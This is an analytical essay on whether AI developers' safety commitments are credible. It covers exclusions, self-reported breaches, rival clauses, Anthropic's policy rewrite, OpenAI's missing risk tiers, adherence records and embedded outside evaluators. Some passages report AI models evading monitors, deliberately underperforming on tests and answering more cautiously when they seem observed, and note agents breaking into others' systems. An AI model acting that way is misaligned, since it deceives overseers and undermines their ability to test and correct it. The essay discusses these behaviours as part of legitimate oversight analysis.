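Every safety rule has limits, and excluding some models does not damage a developer's credibility if outsiders can predict which ones. An exception for models that are "not frontier" doesn't allow this, because the developer decides what the phrase means and can do so after building the model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained to Fortune in April 2025 that OpenAI and others had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. If a developer instead defined the term by the computing power used in training, or by results on named tests, outsiders could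 confirm that an excluded model fell outside the rule.

Exclusions also don't appear in a developer's compliance record. If a developer has 25 releases, puts 20 through its safety procedures and classifies the 5 most inconvenient as out of scope, it has complied 20 times out of 20. Outsiders should therefore count all releases, including those the developer says its rules don't cover, before giving it credit for a perfect record.

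Lateness is easier to judge if outsiders know what was late. If staff tested a model before release but published the results three weeks afterwards, the procedure still served its main purpose. If they also ran the tests three weeks late, the company released the model without knowing whether it was safe. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart from a missing document, so the developer should at least give the test dates when it publishes. If the rule required testing before release but allowed 30 days for publication, most harmless delays would comply with it, and outsiders could take any further delay more seriously.

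### Breaches that a developer reports itself

Anthropic released the second version of its policy in October 2024. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum copy of the announcement, presents it as a more flexible approach that kept the pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished some tests three days late, and in others staff might have gotten slightly better performance from the model by using standard techniques. The company judged that these lapses posed little risk to safety.

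Outsiders should lower their opinion of a developer that reports its own breach, but much less than if they had found the breach themselves. In the earlier figures for gates that are easy to follow, a committed developer slips 2% of the time and an opportunist 10%. If the committed developer reports 90% of its slips and the opportunist 30%, a reported breach lowers the probability that the developer is committed from 0.30 to 0.20. A hidden breach that someone else discovers lowers it from 0.30 to about 0.01.

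If outsiders reacted equally strongly to both, developers would have little reason to report anything. Holden Karnofsky similarly warns in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* against making people afraid to admit mistakes. But Anthropic's lapses were also trivial, and an opportunist could report trivial lapses to look candid while hiding serious ones. Reports are much better evidence when a developer discloses something that could lose it customers or bring in a regulator.

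The new version also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed staff to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. That may be right, but the company still relaxed a deadline after missing it, and a developer that did this after every lapse would always be close to full compliance.

### Relaxing the rules because of a rival

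In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

Before relaxing a safeguard, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause considerably better than an unwritten right to follow competitors. But OpenAI decides whether they are met, the clause gives it more freedom with no downside, and it doesn't have to restore the old safeguards if the rival later improves.

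Anthropic's exception clause became broader with each version. According to GovAI, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it if another developer posed a serious risk because it had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act, which is the closest any of these clauses comes to making an exception burdensome to use.

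Several developers now judge their risks partly by what others do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that if one lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. If each also has a clause that lets it do so once a rival has, and always uses it, each developer's chance of breaking its promise rises to 27%. With twelve developers it would be 72%. Because one release leads to all the others, the most careful developer's promise is hardly more credible than the least careful one's.

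A good argument for a rival clause is that it could serve as the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms hold back because each threatens to race if the other does. But the threat only deters a competitor that would be worse off in a race. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If so, the clause doesn't deter them, and only releases the careful developer from its promise when they go ahead.

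The condition is also hard to verify. Outsiders can see that a rival has released a model, but even other developers know little about the rival's safeguards or the models it uses only internally.

### Anthropic's case for rewriting its policy

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy rather than using the rival clause. Version 3 kept the safeguards already in force but dropped the pledge to pause. It also moved the most demanding safeguards, including protection of model weights against theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

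According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy was to start with strong safeguards and lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones, whereas its new policy is to start with weaker safeguards and strengthen them if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is continuing. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and will grade itself on them. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text.

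Anthropic's main argument is that a developer acting alone can't keep the risk low. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

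The old policy also relied on a dangerous model being recognisable. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last, and thinks a company that paused during it would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

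Some of the safeguards may have been unattainable. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that the highest standard of protection for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. In that case, meeting the requirements that people read into the old policy could have meant pausing for years.

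Karnofsky also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have severely damaged the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but felt the pressure and expected it to grow. With no automatic pause after an alarming conclusion, staff should find it easier to write an honest report.

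Karnofsky concluded from experience with the old policy that ambitious but achievable targets work best. The requirement to block help with biological weapons had brought together teams across the company that would otherwise have had other priorities. The security requirement was less successful. Staff disagreed about whether it covered sophisticated insiders, and they may have focused on a few prominent measures at the expense of many small improvements.

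Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and wanted it sooner. He thought that if Anthropic waited until it needed its escape clause, other developers would learn that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He thought a reasoned revision beforehand would do less harm.

### The critics' case

The critics saw version 3 as confirming their prediction. In a reply to Karnofsky, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he had long argued that no company could protect its models against state-backed hackers in time, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Anthropic employees had told him he didn't understand computer security.

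Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Habryka later set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, and after version 3 of the policy, the market probability was about zero.

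The critics are therefore also complaining about how Anthropic presented the text, which always allowed revisions. Staff encouraged a stronger reading, and the company benefited when people relied on it. Mowshowitz adds that this was the second such disappointment, since many people had earlier understood Anthropic to be promising not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

Mowshowitz also disputes that version 3 merely made the old escape clause more prominent. That clause covered a case where another developer had already reached a dangerous threshold and Anthropic would add only a little to the danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic may be the first to reach such a threshold, and can cite its competitors' behaviour as justification at almost any level of risk. Other developers have less reason to accept losses for safety once the company best known for promising to do so has declared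 it unwise.

The timing gives the critics some further support, because Anthropic removed the old rule just as it was becoming hard to satisfy. In the same month, Anthropic had found it hard to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Version 3 removed the lower of the two thresholds in that area, which described a model able to do all the work of a junior researcher. It also removed the commitment to make a detailed case that such a model was safe. Karnofsky's year of preparation suggests, however, that Opus 4.6 didn't cause the rewrite.

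### What outsiders should infer from version 3

The two sides agree on a good deal. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it but should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its word.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a rule. That is a fair way to decide whether version 3 of Anthropic's policy is a good one, but not to decide how far to rely on what Anthropic says it will do later. In Kydland and Prescott's example, a government promises not to build levees on a flood plain, but the promise is worthless because building them is the right choice once people live there. Outsiders gain little from a developer's promises if it keeps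 only those that still look sensible when they fall due.

Anthropic may well be committed to reducing risk without being committed to any particular rule. Its later decisions to restrict Mythos Preview and delay its next model are consistent with this. That is enough for people who trust the company's judgement, but everyone else has lost a rule they could have held it to.

How much credibility Anthropic lost with people depends on how likely they had thought it was to pause. GovAI's analysts were less worried than others about the pause pledge, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Someone who had put the chance at 80% should now be much more doubtful about the company's other long-range commitments. The smaller promises in version 3 are easier to believe, as Barro and Gordon's model would predict for a less ambitious rule. But publishing a Risk Report demands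 far less of the company than pausing does, so publishing one on time is only weak evidence of how it would handle a harder promise.

Version 3 resembles the American decision in 1934 to raise the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce in peacetime. It wasn't a suspension of the kind countries made under the gold standard, because Anthropic neither named an emergency nor promised to restore the pledge when the emergency ended. Changing a commitment this way can be good policy, but people who relied on the old commitment will want more than another announcement before they rely on the new one.

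Anthropic could have made the change less damaging by giving advance notice, as Kydland and Prescott recommended for monetary rules. Version 3 took effect the day Anthropic announced it, and the company had revised it four more times by July 8. But Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for many of its revisions, so outsiders can at least see what has changed.

### Rewriting without an explanation

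Other developers have explained much less. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, both weakened some commitments without clear justification.

In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version it said only that it might give such experts fuller versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to "may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI research, and added a provision for comparing its risks with those of competitors.

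Two developers are too few to establish a trend, and a company may simplify its public text while its practice stays the same or improves. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a later outside review also found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. Stelling and colleagues contrast the unexplained changes with Anthropic's, which came with long public arguments. An explanation lets outsiders judge whether the developer learned something or merely found the rule inconvenient, though it doesn't restore the old commitment.

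Quietly rewriting rules is especially harmful to the credibility of a compliance record. A developer that weakens a requirement before each release that would have violated it will never be in breach. To notice this, outsiders have to compare the developer's conduct with both the current rule and the one in force when it made the promise.

OpenAI's planned revision is harder to classify. On August 18, 2026, with Astra close to the Critical threshold, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite prompted by events. It is suspicious when a developer changes its rules while a valuable model awaits clearance. But OpenAI had already extended its monitoring and tightened its security, and two weeks later it rated Astra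 Critical under the old framework instead of moving the threshold.

Whether a change adds or removes requirements matters a great deal, because an opportunistic company has little to gain by adding requirements just before a release unless it removes more important ones at the same time. The announcement set no date for the new framework and gave few details. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from early research to public release, including isolated test environments and monitoring. A description of current practice is useful, but it can't replace a rule, because the company can change its practice without breaking a promise.

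### A lighter tier for minor releases

If every exception looks suspicious, a developer might put every release through the full safety review, which would waste a lot of work. For example, if a full review takes 200 hours of staff time and the company makes 50 small updates a year, reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours. The same experts could have spent much of that time on a dangerous model.

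Requiring the full safety procedure for harmless releases could also make the procedure less effective. Karnofsky warns that when people consider a safety requirement unreasonable, they try to meet its letter rather than its spirit, and may come to dislike safety work in general. Staff who have filled in the same form for 49 harmless updates may not read the fiftieth carefully. The developer would then have a long record of compliance, but its staff would have learned to treat the procedure as a formality.

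A lighter tier, written into the rules beforehand, avoids most of this. Every update would get a short set of automatic tests, taking perhaps 10 hours, and any model that beat its predecessor by more than a stated margin would go to full review. If one update in 50 did so, the total would be 700 hours. Even the smallest release would get some testing, so the developer wouldn't simply be assuming that it is harmless. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework went further in reducing the work. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, had complained on X that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given some extra training).

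A developer could save as much time by waiving the full review case by case, but it would then make each decision when it was most eager to release. Also, if it waives the rule for 30 harmless updates a year, a thirty-first waiver for a dangerous model won't stand out. If a written tier covers harmless updates, those 30 comply with the rules and the dangerous model is the only exception.

A developer could abuse the tier by splitting a large advance into small updates. If each of ten updates improves a model by 5%, none looks important, but together they improve it by 63%. To prevent this, the rule should compare each update with the last model that passed a full review, not with the previous update. The developer should also publish the tier it chose for each release and the test results behind the choice, so that a wrong classification is as easy to notice as a missed deadline.

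## How outsiders can check whether the rules were followed

A wrongly classified release, a skipped test or an objection that managers ignored damages a developer's credibility only if somebody notices. A developer also earns no trust by following its release rules unless somebody can confirm that it did.

### Breaches that may go unseen

The earlier limit on what a developer will give up to keep a gate, δV/(1 − δ), assumed that outsiders discover every breach. If they discover a breach only with probability q, the expected loss of trust shrinks in proportion, and the developer keeps the gate only if

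c ≤ qδV/(1 − δ).

With V at 10 and δ at 0.9, the limit is 90 when outsiders discover every breach, 45 when they discover half and 18 when they discover one in five. Outsiders would have to discover at least 56% of breaches to make the developer keep a gate that costs 50. Slow discovery also weakens the promise. If outsiders discover every breach, but five periods late, the limit falls from 90 to 53.

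False alarms also weaken a developer's incentive to follow its rules, because a developer that may lose its reputation through bad luck has less reason to protect it. If outsiders discover half of all breaches but also wrongly conclude that the developer broke its rule at 5% of the gates where it followed it, the limit falls from 45 to about 28.

Breaches can be easier for outsiders to detect in some releases than in others. Suppose a developer loses 2 by keeping the gate for a minor release, 50 by keeping the gate for a dangerous model, and 90 if outsiders discover a breach. If outsiders would notice any breach of the minor gate but would have only a 30% chance of discovering a breach of the dangerous one, the developer keeps every minor gate, since 2 is less than 90, and skips the dangerous one, since 50 is more than the expected loss of 27. A perfect record on minor releases is therefore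 poor evidence that the developer will keep gates that are harder for outsiders to check.

Most real records lie somewhere in between, but a noisy record can still support a reputation. In *Maintaining a Reputation When Strategies Are Imperfectly Observed*, Fudenberg and Levine (1992) studied a patient player whose opponents see only rough signals of its actions. If the opponents think it might be committed to a rule, and keeping the rule produces different signals on average from breaking it, the player can earn nearly as much over the long run as if it could bind itself. Noise slows outsiders' learning but doesn't prevent it. Suppose outsiders hear of a problem after 10% of the gates a developer keeps and 30% of those it skips. They start with a 0.30 probability that the developer is committed to keeping every gate, and the only alternative is that it skips them all. Two reported problems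 over 20 releases, which is typical of a developer that keeps every gate, would raise that probability to 0.81. Six, which is typical of a developer that always skips, would lower it to 0.02.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) showed that an opportunist can't keep such a reputation forever. Once outsiders are 95% sure that a developer is committed, one reported problem lowers their confidence only to 86%, because they attribute it mostly to bad luck. The opportunist then has little to lose from an occasional breach. But if it keeps breaking the rules, problems become more frequent than bad luck can explain, and outsiders eventually realize that it isn't committed. This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine, since the opportunist may profit from its reputation for a long time before then.

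Outsiders should therefore keep checking an AI developer even after they have come to trust it, because that is when an unseen breach would harm the developer least. They also can't count on finding out eventually. That result requires a long series of releases, and a developer may have only a few dangerous models.

### Which steps outsiders can see

Some parts of a release gate leave public traces and others leave almost none.

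| Step | What outsiders can check | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Whether the developer published results, and when | How hard staff tried to draw out dangerous abilities |
| System card | Its date, and whether it contains what the rules promise | Findings that staff left out |
| Sign-off | That the release went ahead | Objections that managers waived |
| Internal use | Only what the developer announces | When staff began using a model, and for what |
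| Holding a model back | Postponements that become public | Models the developer never released |
| Changes to the rules | The old and new versions, if someone kept both | Who asked for the change, and why |

Most of the steps that outsiders can see are paperwork. They can't see the decisions that resemble holding back a dangerous model, such as whether a manager accepts an unwelcome test result. The steps that are easiest for outsiders to count are therefore also the ones that an opportunistic developer loses least by following.

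Internal use is a growing problem because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research months before anyone outside hears of it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful dates METR obtained there. People who watch only public launches never learn that date. Developers' rules may also not fully cover this period. OpenAI's governance document for regulators applies to models it has released externally, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

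### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

Outsiders can still learn a good deal by comparing what a developer promised with what it published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made this comparison for OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's May document for regulators. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for every risk except manipulation.

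According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), none of the system cards for the three major models OpenAI had released since May gave a tier for any of the four risks. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The California law that makes such frameworks binding allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the Midas Project alleged at least three violations.

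OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so results under it can't provide all the missing information.

OpenAI may not have broken its rule, even though its system cards omit the tiers. It promised to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but it did not expressly promise to publish the tiers themselves. It may therefore have assigned tiers without publishing them. However, OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did that for Astra, it could answer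 much of the complaint by publishing the tiers.

A reader can guess Astra's tier for cyberattacks. Tier 3 describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, and OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level, which describes much the same ability. The tier for loss of control is harder to guess. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it, while a Tier 2 model can reliably evade many methods of detection. OpenAI's findings about Astra's ability to evade monitors and deliberately do badly in tests put it somewhere near the border between these two tiers, so the company's own verdict would have told outsiders something they couldn't work out themselves.

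Stating a tier takes almost no effort, so this omission is modest evidence that OpenAI is either careless about its newer rules or reluctant to commit to a verdict. But a company trying to hide problems with control is unlikely to have published the findings about evasion. Anyone can repeat the comparison for later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The case also shows how much a check depends on the wording of the rule. In the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, many elements were missing or too vague. Outsiders can't catch a developer breaking a rule that doesn't say what the developer must do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes a more basic argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and that outsiders need far more evidence before they can usefully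 audit anything.

Both problems call for more detail, but an outsider doesn't need to resolve the scientific questions about loss of control to see whether a developer ran a test it had promised to run. Whether it ran the test is what matters for judging whether it keeps its word.

### A record of every release

The Midas Project had to piece its comparison together from separate documents. A developer could spare outsiders this work by publishing a single adherence record, with a row for every release and every important internal deployment. Here is an invented example.

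| Release | Rules in force | Steps due | Steps done | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small update, March 3 | Version 2.1, light tier | Automatic tests before release | Tests finished March 1 | None |
| Programming model, March 20 | Version 2.1, light tier | Automatic tests before release; system card on release | Tests finished March 17; card published April 9 | Card 20 days late; disclosed March 20 |
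| Leading model, internal use from April 10 | Version 2.2, full review | Full tests and sign-off before internal use | Tests finished April 6; sign-off April 9, over one objection | None |
| Leading model, planned for May 12 | Version 2.2, full review | Safeguards report before release | Report unfinished | None; release postponed |

The record should include minor releases mainly because this lets outsiders spot omissions. Customers can see which models a developer offers, so if it offers 30 and the record has 27 rows, they know three are missing and can ask why. If the record covered only "major" releases, the developer could leave out an awkward model by calling it minor, and nobody could tell from the list that it was missing.

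The column for rules in force helps outsiders spot a developer that weakens a requirement just before it would have violated that requirement. In the example, the rules changed between the March and April releases, so a reader would compare versions 2.1 and 2.2. The dates show whether a test was done late or only documented late. Including the postponed release gives the developer credit for waiting when a safeguard was unfinished, which a list of completed launches would leave out. It would also help to include how many days the gate delayed each release and whether a rival was about to launch.

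The developer should add each row on the day of release and make later corrections as dated additions, so that it can't quietly erase a bad result. If a test report is too sensitive to publish, the developer could instead publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the text. A reviewer who later reads the report can recompute the code and confirm that staff wrote the report before the release.

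Parts of such a record already exist. OpenAI promises to publish a log of material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days of each change. But it also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it updates a model. Outsiders can't list these tests as due, because the wording never requires them. A useful record needs rules that specify which tests must happen, for which models and by when.

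Developers write their own adherence records, so a dishonest developer could record a test it never ran or describe a weak test as a full one. Outside reviewers could deter this by checking a few entries at random. If a developer makes 50 minor releases a year and skips the tests on 10, a reviewer who examines 5 releases chosen at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one breach. If the developer skips the tests on just one release, the chance is only 10%. Because random checks are likely to miss a single deliberate breach, even though they work well against bad habits, reviewers should examine every high-stakes release and sample the rest.

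Outsiders also learn more about a developer's character from surprise checks than from announced ones. An opportunist that expects only a 10% chance of discovery would skip any gate that reduces its payoff by more than 9. If a later check shows that a developer kept a gate that reduced its payoff by 20, outsiders have evidence that it isn't an opportunist, which they couldn't have gotten if it had known they were watching.

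### Reviews of whether a developer followed its rules

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how outsiders could check whether a company followed its own safety framework. These compliance reviews don't assess whether the framework is any good. By the time the paper was published, two companies, Anthropic and G42 of Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning one.

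The company must first decide who does the checking. Large accounting firms have audit experience but may not understand AI tests, while organisations such as METR understand the tests but have less audit experience. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two for a more ambitious review. The reviewer may read only policies and organisation charts, or may also see internal reports, interview staff and inspect the company's monitoring systems. The reviewer can judge compliance directly against the framework's text, or first turn the text into a list of specific controls and check each one.

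The company chooses what to disclose about a compliance review, from nothing to a detailed report with follow-up actions. It can tell some audiences more than others, for example by publishing the overall result and sending regulators a summary. A bad result may have no consequences, or it may delay certain releases until the company complies.

In the least demanding version of a review, an accounting firm reads the company's policies, the company announces that a review took place, and no release waits for the result. An opportunist could pass this as easily as a committed developer, so it should hardly change outsiders' minds. The most demanding version would be much more informative. Reviewers would examine how staff applied the rules, and the company would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. Even then, the review every 12 months that Homewood and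 colleagues suggest would find many breaches long after the model was in use. OpenAI went from releasing Astra to cancelling its successor in less than four weeks. Homewood and colleagues also list reviews triggered by particular events, and for a dangerous model the natural trigger is the decision to release it.

Reviews can improve a developer's conduct as well as reveal it. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Published reviews also help rival developers. One that promises restraint only if others hold back needs to know whether they are doing so, and a published review is better evidence than a competitor's assurance.

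### Employees who report a breach

Employees often know about a breach long before any reviewer does, and they also know about objections and rushed tests that never reach a system card. Protecting those who speak up can therefore raise q substantially. If 20 people know that managers skipped a gate, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, outsiders hear of the breach 18% of the time, and the developer would keep a gate costing up to 16. If protection against dismissal and lawsuits raises each person's chance to 5%, outsiders hear of it 64% of the time, and the limit rises to 58, so the developer would keep the gate that costs 50.

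Real employees don't decide independently. They work for the same managers, and many hold shares that would fall in value if they reported something serious. A company can also keep a decision within a small group. If only three people know about it, outsiders have a 14% chance of finding out, even at the higher reporting rate. Employees may also be wrong or hold a grudge, so a report is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a breach. Reports are most useful when a reviewer inside the company can follow them up.

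### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having such reviewers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

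Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR had begun this work. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the team's members have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories defined beforehand, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified.

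Those terms are better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the review altogether, and they based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic removed nothing, but an absence of redactions is reassuring only if the reviewers saw enough sensitive material for the company to have something to remove.

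METR has also examined other companies. In October 2026, it publicly reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

The fullest example of inside access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's next models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

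Anthropic's policy has a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

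METR also read the private version of that report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was an acceleration of just under a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

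METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

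Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, since the company's best estimate was below two. But it left out the most important doubt, which was whether the company had reached a threshold in its own rules. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this from the public report because the evidence existed only inside the company. Nearly four months passed between July 15 and METR's review. That is a long time for outsiders not to know whether a developer has reached such a threshold if its models are improving twice as fast as before.

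The episode also reflects well on Anthropic, which gave METR the private report and let it publish the discrepancy. An opportunist would have had strong reasons not to. But Anthropic had publicly promised this access at a time when several companies' agents had broken into other people's systems, so refusing it would also have damaged trust in the company.

Readers have to take much of METR's main conclusion on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR itself wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can tell what kind of evidence is missing. Brinsa reports that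 Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The stated reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how to do AI research faster would help a competitor and could make a race worse, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all. Cotra had argued before the assessment appeared that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Because most of the best evidence is missing, someone who doesn't already trust METR has less reason to trust its conclusion.

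### How far to trust the reviewers

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that people who join the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise their new friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators therefore can't solve the problem simply by avoiding staff. A company could rotate them, or have a second team that has never worked there examine their conclusions.

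METR's independence is fairly good by these standards. It is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove. It took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, although the company gave it free use of its models. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February report, finding in May that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. However, METR made that criticism before its staff had desks at the company, and it still needs Anthropic's consent to get in. During the assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests. A developer that can end a reviewer's access, or replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one, has some influence over the reviewer even if it never does either.

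Giving reviewers access also creates risks for the developer. Reviewers may learn how it protects its model weights or trains its models, and someone could steal that information from them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in one room would reduce the risk. Developers can also exaggerate the risk, so outsiders should ask which fact each redaction protects.

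Good reviews are also expensive. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to answer one main question about one company. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and such people can earn far more by building models. Reviewers can't give every minor update this much attention, so a public adherence record with random checks would have to cover most releases, with experts reserved for those that could be dangerous.

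Checking also changes how staff work, because they may spend more time on whatever they expect an auditor to examine and less on other things. At the Texas City refinery, managers watched the injury rate, which improved while leaks increased. A developer that knows reviewers count system cards will publish its cards on time, and outsiders may take this as a sign that it also listens to objections. To avoid that mistake, reviewers should vary what they examine and sometimes choose a step they have never asked about.

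AI models add to this problem because some of them behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave leading models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. A developer could therefore run every test its rules require, and a reviewer could confirm each one, and the results could still make the model look safer than it is. Chiodo proposes sampling how a model behaves when nothing suggests to it that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is unconvinced because examining real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

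## When a record is not enough: legal duties and outside decision-makers

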